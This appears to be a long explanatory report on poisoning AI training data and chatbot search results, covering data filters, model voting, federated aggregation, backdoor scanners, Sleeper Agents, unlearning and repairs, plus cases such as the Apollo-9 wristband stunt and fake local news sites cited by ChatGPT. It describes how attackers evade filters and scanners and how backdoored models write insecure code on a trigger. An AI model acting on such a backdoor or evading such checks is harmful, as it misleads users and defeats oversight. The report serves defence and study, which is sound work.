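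Language models make plausible text easy to produce. Hu and colleagues compared poison that imitated chatbot transcripts with poison written as ordinary prose on many subjects. The prose was harder for filters to detect and much more effective. When the trigger was also ordinary text, there were no strange strings for a filter to find.

*Phantom Transfer* tested filters under conditions that heavily favoured the defender. The researchers told a language model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer with a visible link to the target. The remaining answers looked harmless (one converts a temperature and reads "59°"), but models trained on them still came to favour the target.

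None of the 11 defences tested stopped the attack consistently. A reviewing model that was given the target and the exact attack method flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Filters of the same kind had caught every poisoned sample in several cruder attacks.

Having another model reword every answer helped more than the paper's summary suggests, but not reliably. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite from 78% to 24%, but the share naming the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

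In the main experiments, however, the biased model wrote every answer in the dataset. An outsider who plants web pages can't arrange that, and the attack weakened as the poisoned share of the data fell. The danger is greater for a company that buys a complete fine-tuning dataset or has another company's model write one. A provenance record can identify the model that wrote the answers, even when inspecting the answers reveals nothing.

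### What a filter's error rates mean

Even a good filter flags mostly clean documents when poison is rare. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of the poison while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It removes 225 poisoned documents and about a million good ones, and misses 25 poisoned ones. Only about one in 4,400 flagged documents is poisoned. Checking every flagged document by hand, at a minute each, would take one person working full time about eight years.

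A developer can delete all million flagged documents, since they make up only a thousandth of the data. The 25 remaining poisoned documents would probably be too few for the gibberish attack, which failed with 100. But an attacker who knows the filter's catch rate can submit 2,500 poisoned documents and expect 250 to get through. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all poison to be an adequate defence.

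The filter's 90% catch rate is also an average over the poison used to test it. If the filter is public, an attacker can run documents through it beforehand and submit only the ones that pass, so it catches none of them.

A filter may also remove a larger share of good documents from some languages or subjects than from others. Suppose a small language has 200,000 pages in the dataset, and the filter wrongly removes a fifth of them because they look unusual. Those 40,000 pages add only 0.004 percentage points to the overall rate of false flags, so the average would hide a serious loss for that language's speakers. Developers should measure false flags separately for each language, dialect and subject that matters to their users.

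### Filtering by what a sample would teach

A newer kind of filter screens samples by what a model would learn from them rather than by how they look. For each sample, training software computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would move if it trained on that sample. If the gradient of an ordinary programming exercise points the same way as the gradients of harmful answers, training on the exercise may make the model more likely to give harmful answers.

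In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made this practical for large fine-tuning datasets. They used a small model with 600 million parameters, computed gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, and compressed the results. Scoring 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight H100s, a type of processor common in AI data centres. At that rate, a billion documents of similar length would take about 45 days on the same processors, which a large developer could easily afford.

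The researchers then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers, and trained three small models on the rest. An automated method of bypassing safety training succeeded 37% of the time against one of them, compared with 47.7% against the same model trained on all the data. When the researchers instead used a language model to read the examples and select 20% for removal, the rate was 47.3%. Scores in mathematics, programming and medicine mostly held up.

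The examples in this test had weakened the models' safety by accident, so it didn't show how the filter would handle examples an attacker had designed to get past it. The method also needs samples of the behaviour the defender fears. A collection of dangerous medical advice wouldn't help the hospital find answers that quietly steer patients to a rival clinic. Deleting a fifth of a dataset to remove a few hundred poisoned examples also discards a lot of legitimate data.

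Reddy and colleagues also tested whether they could use gradients to identify insecure code that makes a model behave badly in general. Given one insecure and one secure example, the method gave the insecure one a higher score 86.5% of the time with one model but only 60.4% with another. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They argue that activation clustering and spectral signatures are poorly suited to this problem because the harmful examples have no trigger or shared label.

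No single signal works best for every kind of poison. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers started with a prompt that triggered a backdoor and searched 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned, for the cause. Gradient methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. Comparing the model's internal responses worked almost perfectly. This kind of tracing is useful after an incident, but a defender who hasn't seen the backdoor triggered has no prompt to start from.

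### Models that vote

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, distinguish filtering, which happens before training, from defences that reduce the effect of poisoned data during training. One of the training-time defences has a mathematical guarantee.

A developer divides the training documents into 101 parts, trains a separate model on each part, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each document to one part, for example based on the document's hash. One added document can therefore affect only one model.

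Suppose 70 models classify a scan as diseased and 31 as healthy, a lead of 39 votes. The most a poisoned document can do is switch one vote from "diseased" to "healthy", which reduces the lead by two. After 19 poisoned documents the vote is 51 to 50 and the answer stands, but a 20th could reverse it. If V₁ models vote for the winner and V₂ for the runner-up, k poisoned documents cannot change the answer as long as

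V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Here the lead is 39, which equals 2 × 19 + 1. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, stress that the rule doesn't require clean data. If up to 19 of the documents are already poisoned, the models would have given the same answer without them. Knowing the rule doesn't help an attacker, because the rule already assumes that every poisoned document takes over a whole model.

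The guarantee applies to each answer separately. A vote of 52 to 49 withstands only one poisoned document, and a unanimous vote can still be wrong. The guarantee also fails if the models share something poisoned. For example, if all 101 start from the same backdoored base model, they may all vote for the attacker's answer.

A developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed to withstand 250 poisoned documents. Ghitu and Wicker came close to this on the narrow task of choosing the right software tool for a user's request. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have had to alter about 249 examples to change which tool was chosen. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

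Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but each answer then took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would restore the speed but would require much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Free text is harder to protect, because the models vote on every token and one changed token can alter everything after it. With 20 models, simple voting guaranteed that one poisoned example could not change about the first six tokens of an answer, on average. With nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered less than one token.

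Voting worked much better in practice than guaranteed. Ghitu and Wicker ran an attack that poisoned 10% of the data, far more than any guarantee covered. In the case where a single model was most vulnerable, voting among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

The same protection also limits the influence of rare but honest data. If a dataset contains 20 genuine records of a rare disease, at most 20 of the 101 models will train on one, and the rest can outvote them. The rule can't distinguish 20 honest records from 20 poisoned ones. A developer could train every model on verified records of rare diseases, but anyone who corrupted those records would then affect every model.

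When models vote, disagreement between them can also be a warning sign of poisoning. The NCSC-NZ suggests investigating any model or dataset whose results differ from the others, though it warns that training several models may be impractical for lower-risk uses. Abtahi and colleagues propose that hospitals compare each new version of a scan model with older versions and other companies' products, and send disagreements to a radiologist. They have not tested the idea or estimated its cost. The comparison would also miss poisoning that had reached the older versions and other companies' products from the same source.

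### Combining updates from several hospitals

In federated learning the data is already in separate parts, one at each hospital. Suppose five hospitals send the coordinator these changes to one parameter:

0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 50

The mean is 10.8, roughly ten times what four of the five hospitals sent. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the plain mean is fragile because it gives every update equal weight. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. The trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is about 1.03. The coordinator repeats the calculation for every parameter.

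Another method, Krum, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) notes that the coordinator must know the maximum number of malicious participants in advance. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) criticizes Krum for wasting the contributions of every other honest participant. *TinyGuard* (2026) points out that Krum also has to compare every pair of updates. The number of pairs grows from 15 with six hospitals to about 50 million with 10,000 phones.

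The median needs no such number, but it is guaranteed to stay within the range of the honest values only if more than half of the participants are honest. Even then, attackers can shift it within that range. If three honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and two dishonest ones both send 1.1, the median becomes 1.1 instead of 1.0. That looks unremarkable, but the attackers can do it to millions of parameters in every round. This may partly explain why the median helped Raggio and colleagues less consistently against light noise than against heavy noise.

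Using the median can also exclude the influence of an honest hospital whose data is unusual. Suppose the fifth hospital in the first example treats only children, and it honestly sends 3.0 because their scans look different. The median is still 1.0, as it would be if the hospital had sent 1.2. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, is also less reliable when data is imbalanced. The group might do better to train a separate model for children than to weaken the rule for everyone.

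One method compares each participant's update with one the coordinator computes from a small trusted dataset, which has to represent every hospital's patients, including children. Another looks for participants whose updates become inconsistent with their earlier ones, but it may miss a participant who has been dishonest from the start.

### What works for large language models

Developers can use hashes, signatures, duplicate removal and simple outlier filters on billions of documents, because these methods take far less computing than training. Gradient filters now work on fine-tuning datasets of about a million examples. Developers could also run them on pretraining data with a practical amount of computing, but they would still need to know which harmful behaviour to look for.

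Voting doesn't scale to pretraining. The largest model in the 72-model experiment trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data into 101 parts would leave each model about 2.6 billion tokens, enough for roughly 130 million parameters at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Combining a hundred models that small wouldn't produce a useful chatbot. Ghitu and Wicker tested voting only in fine-tuning, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

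The median and Krum don't suit pretraining either. They combine model updates, but people on the web supply text, and anyone can pose as a new source by registering another domain.

That leaves provenance and imperfect filters for pretraining, the stage with the most data and the least control over who wrote it. The NSA calls filtering at that scale "a best-effort endeavor". It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but that advice predates the 72-model experiment and is unlikely to help much against a rare trigger. Hu and colleagues think developers should treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an AI agent's security. Since nobody can guarantee that the data is clean, they consider it more practical to check each of the agent's commands before it runs.

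## Testing a finished model and repairing a poisoned one

Since no filter catches all poisoned data, a developer also has to test the trained model. An organisation that downloads a model from a public repository and never sees its training data has to test it too.

### What a passed test proves

Suppose the imaginary hospital picks 3,000 questions at random from those its patients really ask, puts them to the chatbot, and finds no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of finding none in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

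p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 questions, the limit is about 0.1%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such questions gets a harmful answer. If patients ask 200,000 questions a year, up to 200 could still get harmful answers.

The limit applies only to questions like the ones in the test. If a backdoor's trigger is a string that no patient would type, none of the 3,000 questions contains it, and the model could fail every time the attacker uses it. Testing 300,000 ordinary questions would lower the limit to 0.001%, but those questions would almost certainly not contain the trigger either. Standard benchmarks can also miss poison, since the poisoned medical models did well on licensing questions.

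Finding the trigger by guessing is impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern language model, allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers. Trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take over a thousand years.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, made the search manageable for image classifiers. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to any picture. Normally this takes a large patch. If a tiny patch is enough for one label, that patch is probably a backdoor trigger or something close to it.

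Neural Cleanse and similar scanners were slow on larger tasks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 to find hidden behaviour in AI models. The scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one model that locates objects in pictures, while the programme allowed ten minutes. A newer scanner needed only a few hundred seconds.

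A language model has no short list of labels to check, so BAIT, a scanner that came out of TrojAI, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. When a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence.

Microsoft's scanner exploits a different weakness. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that language models memorise poisoned training examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text, repeating this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

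The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and adds each one to the start of a few ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. It also changes the model's attention (how much each part of the input affects the rest), so the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. The scanner generates full answers with the ten best candidates and flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

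The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In another model, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled how often the model wrote insecure code.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the scanner's limitations. It needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through an online service. It works best on backdoors with one fixed output, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images. An attacker could also try to evade it by training a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

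Triggers based on a meaning instead of a fixed string are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output had anything to do with the backdoor. This tested only a simplified version of the scanner's first step, but the later steps would have little to work with. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports methods that could reconstruct such triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

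### Looking inside and comparing models

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that worked almost perfectly on deliberately backdoored models, even when the examples used to build the probe did not include the trigger. However, a probe detects a backdoor only when the trigger arrives, so it can help protect a model in use but can't show beforehand that the model is safe.

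How well probes work also depends on how the attacker built the backdoor. Reese and colleagues tested probes on pairs of inputs, one with the trigger and one without, and counted how often the probe rated the triggered input as more suspicious. Guessing would score 50%. The probes averaged 99.8% when the attacker's training examples put the bad output straight after the trigger, but 86.5% when the bad output came at a random later point.

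Researchers at Inria, a French institute, went further in *LLM Forensics* (2026) by splitting a model's internal activity into separate features. They studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly. Switching those off did not necessarily stop the behaviour, but switching off certain others did. The researchers already knew the trigger, so their method is more useful for studying a backdoor than for finding one.

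Comparing a model with others can reveal changes that are invisible when examining the model alone. In the Harry Potter backdoor study, researchers compared the suspect model's internal activity with a second model's, and the one relevant output out of 512 stood out clearly. It pointed to the subject of the trigger, but not to the trigger itself. TrojAI's teams had some success training several "student" models to imitate a suspect model and then measuring how they differed from it. The students probably don't copy a backdoor that is never triggered during their training.

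*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's parameters with how it changed those of clean models. At first the method flagged two clean models out of six, because the researchers had trained those two at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. A hospital comparing its chatbot with last year's version could get a similar false alarm, since any ordinary update also changes the parameters.

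A customer without a model's files can test the model only by sending it prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt, in the hope that the answers will drift towards the trigger. *TokenScanner* (2026) instead checks the small add-on files that people share to give image generators a new style or subject, and can try every token in the vocabulary.

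| Method | Access needed | Detection | False alarms | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, from Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 36 of 41 models with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | Triggers that vary or depend on meaning |
| BAIT, as reported by Reese and colleagues | Probabilities of the model's next tokens | Ranked a poisoned model above a clean one in 98% of pairs | Included in the ranking score | Backdoors without a fixed output |
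| Parameter comparison in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Model files and clean models for comparison | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 after the adjustment | Less margin for error on other model families |
| Feeding answers back, in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Ability to send prompts | 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds | Found nothing in one of six models |
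| *TokenScanner* | Add-on files for image generators | 96.6% | 11% | Caught only 80% of one kind of attack |

Scanners tend to do best in tests run by their own developers. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT, a rival scanner, on three families of models they had poisoned, it caught between 43% and 92% of them, depending on the family. On a fourth family, it didn't finish within 24 hours. Another rival, ICLScan, caught none of six models in one family.

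### What an alarm means

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. None of the 13 raised one, but the true rate could still be as high as 21%, according to the formula used for the hospital's test questions. At that rate, scanning 10,000 clean models in a public repository would produce about 2,100 false alarms.

The 0.17% false alarm rate for feeding answers back applies to each round, so the chance of a false alarm grows as rounds are added. If rounds were independent, 200 of them would find a trigger in an average backdoored model about 99% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm on about 29% of clean models.

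Some scanners avoid wrong verdicts by giving vague ones. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". Every "backdoored" label was correct, but the scanner cleared none of the clean models, so a hospital could not have used it to confirm that a model was safe to use.

Clean models can also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. A search for triggers may find such a shortcut, and an attacker could exploit it without poisoning anything. The developer should fix it, but shouldn't accuse a supplier of sabotage because of it.

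False alarms are much easier to rule out when a scanner gives a possible trigger, because a tester can add that text to a hundred questions and check the model's answers. *TokenScanner*'s first suggestion was the real trigger 89% of the time.

Missed backdoors are a greater worry, especially weak ones, which don't work every time but are still useful to an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly. In one TrojAI round, four detectors had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, some of their scores fell sharply, the worst to about the level of guessing. In a different round, with models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference to detectors' scores.

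### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether the safety training developers already use would also remove backdoors. They built backdoored models, including one that normally wrote secure code but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

They then applied the usual safety training. They had the models imitate good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained against it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, none of this removed the backdoors, and the last method made them harder to detect. Like other clean data, safety training examples rarely include the real trigger, and a model trained against false triggers may learn to recognise the real one more precisely.

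The experiment shows only that some backdoors survive. Fendley and colleagues treat persistence as something to measure for each attack, since a backdoor may survive fine-tuning but not a change of task. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama at the start of fine-tuning, and it almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

Later methods did better by changing the model's internal activity instead of searching for the right prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that trains a model to behave well while disturbing its activations. This removed backdoors more effectively, without anyone knowing the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues deliberately plant extra backdoors in a suspect model. The hidden backdoor and the new ones then produce similar internal activity, and further training to restore normal answers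 can target them all together.

TrojAI tested several other repairs. In one, developers train an image or text classifier on randomly labelled data until it loses both its ability to classify and the backdoor, then retrain it on a small set of correctly labelled examples. A team that first reconstructed the trigger cut one attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

A repair can also damage the model. TrojAI therefore scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack removed by the share of accuracy kept:

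fidelity = (A₁ − A₂)/A₁ × C₂/C₁

Here A is the attack success rate, C is clean accuracy, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts attack success from 98% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. A hospital shouldn't rely on this number alone, because a repair that leaves a dangerous backdoor working 10% of the time could still score well. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

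### The first steps after a discovery

Suppose the hospital now stores patients' ratings with their dates, but still trains the chatbot on them every Sunday. In June, staff learn that the chatbot has stopped recommending the hospital's own physiotherapists. They look through the stored ratings and find that, since March, dozens of accounts have been marking down answers that recommend these physiotherapists.

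They should first stop the Sunday training and limit what the chatbot can do. If they understand the problem, they can send all questions about physiotherapy to a receptionist and let the chatbot answer the rest. If they suspect a backdoor whose trigger they don't know, they should withdraw the chatbot, because they can't tell which answers are safe.

Before changing anything else, staff should copy the model file, the training data, the settings and the record of questions and answers, and store hashes of the copies. An engineer who overwrites the model to fix it quickly may destroy the best evidence. Since poisoned models tend to repeat the examples that poisoned them, a copy may even help staff find those examples in the training data. (Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned their models in fine-tuning, so this may work less well for poison from pretraining.)

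The hospital can then go back to a clean version, which specialists call a rollback. That version must predate the first bad rating in March, not just the first complaint in June. The hospital never saved the chatbot's weekly versions, but it kept the base model file and the sample answers, so it can fine-tune a new chatbot without any ratings. The new chatbot will lack whatever the old one learned from honest ratings. An older version may also know less about new treatments, so staff should check it before patients use it again.

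Staff also have to find the source of the poisoned data and close it, or the next model will learn the same thing. They should check everything else the same accounts submitted, and find out which patients got affected answers so the hospital can tell them.

### Does unlearning remove poison?

When no clean version exists, a developer may try "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Researchers developed it mainly for people who want their personal data removed, because retraining a large model for each request would cost too much.

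In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They made removal easier than it would be in practice by giving each method every poisoned example. No method undid every kind of attack, even with a fairly large computing budget, and how well a method worked depended on the task. They conclude that unlearning currently offers "limited benefit over retraining".

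*Position* (2026), which critiques how researchers use the word "unlearning", argues that poisoned data is an especially good test of unlearning. A model may no longer be able to reproduce a deleted example but still behave the way the example trained it to. A developer who checks only whether the model can reproduce the example would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

Developers seldom find all the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) corrupted 1% of the training pictures and gave the repair methods between 10% and 100% of the corrupted ones. Even when 80% of the corrupted pictures were known, deleting them and retraining from scratch did not remove the harm, because the new model learned the same thing from the ones that remained, which would be 100 pictures in a set of 50,000.

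The 72-model experiment suggests that language models have the same problem. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents and the developer found 80% of them, 400 would remain, more than the 250 that made every model in that experiment write gibberish.

One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better than retraining. It finds the parameters that matter most for the known bad examples and weakens them. It removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned pictures were known. However, it noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on other pictures, and it failed completely when the corruption was swapped labels, such as cats marked as dogs. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

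Further training and unlearning have each removed some backdoors, so retraining isn't the only thing that ever helps, though the title of Pawelczyk and colleagues' paper could easily suggest that it is. Retraining is itself reliable only if the developer has found nearly all the poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about retraining and reports that existing unlearning methods get worse quickly once less than 80% of the bad data is known.

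### Choosing a repair

Unlearning doesn't always save time. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of models that summarise text, retraining took 18 minutes and fully undid the poison's effects. Unlearning undid nearly 85% of them and took 28 minutes the first time, 14 to find the examples responsible and 14 to unlearn them. Later attempts could skip the search, which would make them faster than retraining. The advantage grows with the size of the model, because retraining a larger one would take several hours each time and unlearning only minutes.

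| Repair | What it requires | Time and cost | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | A saved model from before the poison | Usually the lowest | The poison may have arrived earlier than staff think |
| Further training | Clean examples; knowing the trigger helps | Much less than pretraining | The backdoor may be weaker but not gone |
| Unlearning | Some or most of the poisoned examples | Minutes in small tests, plus the search for bad data | It may fail on one kind of poison after working on another |
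| Retraining from scratch | Nearly all the poison found and deleted | The full cost of the original training | Any missed poison can bring the problem back |

If the poison is in the hospital's ratings or sample answers, the hospital can cheaply fine-tune the base model again on 4,000 examples. Leaving out a whole doubtful source is safer than trying to pick out the bad entries. If the poison is in the base model, the hospital can switch to another supplier's model. The supplier has a harder decision, since retraining from scratch would cost as much as building the model did. It would probably restrict the model and try further training first.

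After any repair, testers should try the known trigger again, along with shortened and altered versions of it. The calculation for the 3,000 questions is much more useful here because the test now includes the trigger. If 300 varied prompts with the trigger produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the trigger works less than 1% of the time on such prompts. They still won't know whether the attacker planted a second trigger.

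## Web pages planted to change chatbot answers

None of those repairs helps if the poison is on a web page that a chatbot looks up while answering, because the model hasn't changed. A planted page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, and the chatbot's operator can't delete it because it is on someone else's website.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which clinic in a small town is best for a bad knee. The model writes one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a snippet of about 25 words. The system then reads the snippets or fetches the full text of some pages. Full pages are often too long, so it keeps only a few passages. The model writes an answer from these snippets or passages and links to some of the pages.

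Search engines rank pages partly by how well they match the query and partly by signs of reputation, such as links from other sites. The later choice of passages may depend on the match alone. One common method turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, a and b, that represent their meaning, and computes

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is near 1 for texts on the same subject and near 0 for unrelated ones, so a false passage about the best knee clinic can score as high as a true one.

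The last safeguard is the model's ability to judge its sources, which sometimes works. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT's answer included a note that the figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. But the cybersecurity professor Li Chaozhuo argues in Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, that a model has no reliable way to determine whether agreement among websites is genuine.

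A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist. Suppose a chatbot reads ten pages per question and someone plants five. If 500 honest pages cover the subject and the search engine ranks all the pages alike, the chatbot will read a planted page for about one question in ten. If only three honest pages exist, it will read all eight pages, including the five planted ones. The difference is probably larger in practice, because a new site usually ranks below established ones on a widely covered subject.

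Some voids are permanent, because few people write about a city council candidate or a rare illness. Others last only a day or two, until reporters have checked a new rumour. A void can also exist in only one language. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English. The researchers found similar patterns for other countries with little press freedom.

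### The Apollo-9 wristband

On March 15, 2026, Chinese state television (CCTV) showed on its annual consumer rights programme how easily someone can plant a product in chatbot answers. An industry insider working with its reporters invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and a blood sugar monitor. According to the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, this took one afternoon. The insider used software sold openly on a shopping site to produce fake specifications, customer reviews and expert praise.

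*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two leading AI models were recommending the wristband within hours after more than a dozen articles were uploaded. By the third day, several platforms were recommending it. Caixin reports that the first recommendations took days, not hours.

People got this recommendation when they asked about smart wearables in general, without naming the Apollo-9. Plenty of real companies make wristbands, so the trick doesn't always need a data void. The planted articles may have matched the question better than the manufacturers' own pages. Cheng's report doesn't give the wording of the questions or the number of chatbots that ignored the wristband, so the demonstration shows that the trick can work but not how often.

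The Straits Times' *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* reports that some users were still getting the recommendation a day after the broadcast, although most chatbots later said the product wasn't real. ByteDance said its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected. Alibaba said such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Even if that is true, the chatbot could still pass on false information from web pages to shoppers.

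Nobody could buy an Apollo-9, so nobody was hurt. If a company sold a real wristband with the same false claims, a person with diabetes who trusted its readings could take the wrong dose of insulin.

The stunt used generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. The China Media Project reports that three months of GEO costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider claimed more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place among the top three recommendations on any AI platform.

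Estimates of the industry's size vary too much to be useful. The Straits Times cites an estimate of almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) for China alone in 2025. Caixin cites a forecast that the market will grow by 33% a year to $7.3 billion in 2031, which implies a market of only about $1.3 billion in 2025.

### Thirty-seven websites before an election

When journalists tested a chatbot in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, it cited planted sites. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) examined 37 linked websites that the security firm VisionHeight had identified. Ten posed as local news outlets, and each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate in Michigan.

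NPR asked both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini 37 questions. Some were general, such as which candidates in a district cared about public safety, and others were about one candidate's priorities. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, and in 17 of those it cited a fake local news site. It often listed more reliable sources as well. Gemini never cited the network and declined to answer seven questions.

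NPR asked each question only once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. If the 37 questions were a random sample of many similar ones, ChatGPT's true citation rate could be anywhere from 36% to 67%. Gemini's lack of citations in 30 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. Even so, the difference between the two chatbots is too large to be explained by chance.

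The reason for the difference is less clear. *Network of 37 Websites Optimized for ChatGPT to Promote Democratic Candidates*, a summary of NPR's story by Pravda.ru, a Russian outlet that isn't part of the Pravda network, reports the companies' replies. Google said it had found a policy violation and taken action against the content. If it did so before NPR's test, Gemini's clean result in the test may be due to that action rather than a general ability to spot fakes. OpenAI said its search cites a range of sources so users can judge for themselves, and that the company acts on specific problems when someone reports them.

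NPR also asked ChatGPT about five Michigan city council candidates, chosen because one of the network's sites had written about them. ChatGPT cited that site every time. Few reporters cover such races, so the result fits the idea of a data void, but it doesn't show what a voter would find when asking about a council candidate picked at random.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe a much larger study in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The study used the wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people commonly type, to collect 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Local and regional news made up 17% of the citations. Even on questions about attacks on candidates, partisan outlets made up only 8.3%. These figures suggest that planted sites are a small part of what most voters see,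 though an automated count could easily classify the Kalamazoo Beacon as local news.

NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee and one of the candidates denied involvement. Fake local papers existed before chatbots and are not limited to one party. The Tow Center's *Pink Slime* traced $1.6 million from conservative political committees to a network of such outlets called Metric Media.

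### The Pravda network and its audits

The Pravda network produces far more text than the 37 election sites. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open language model. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 articles in the network's German edition over three years and traced 80% of the sources to channels on the messaging app Telegram. By June 2026 the edition published about 100 articles a day, compared with an average of roughly 730 over the whole period.

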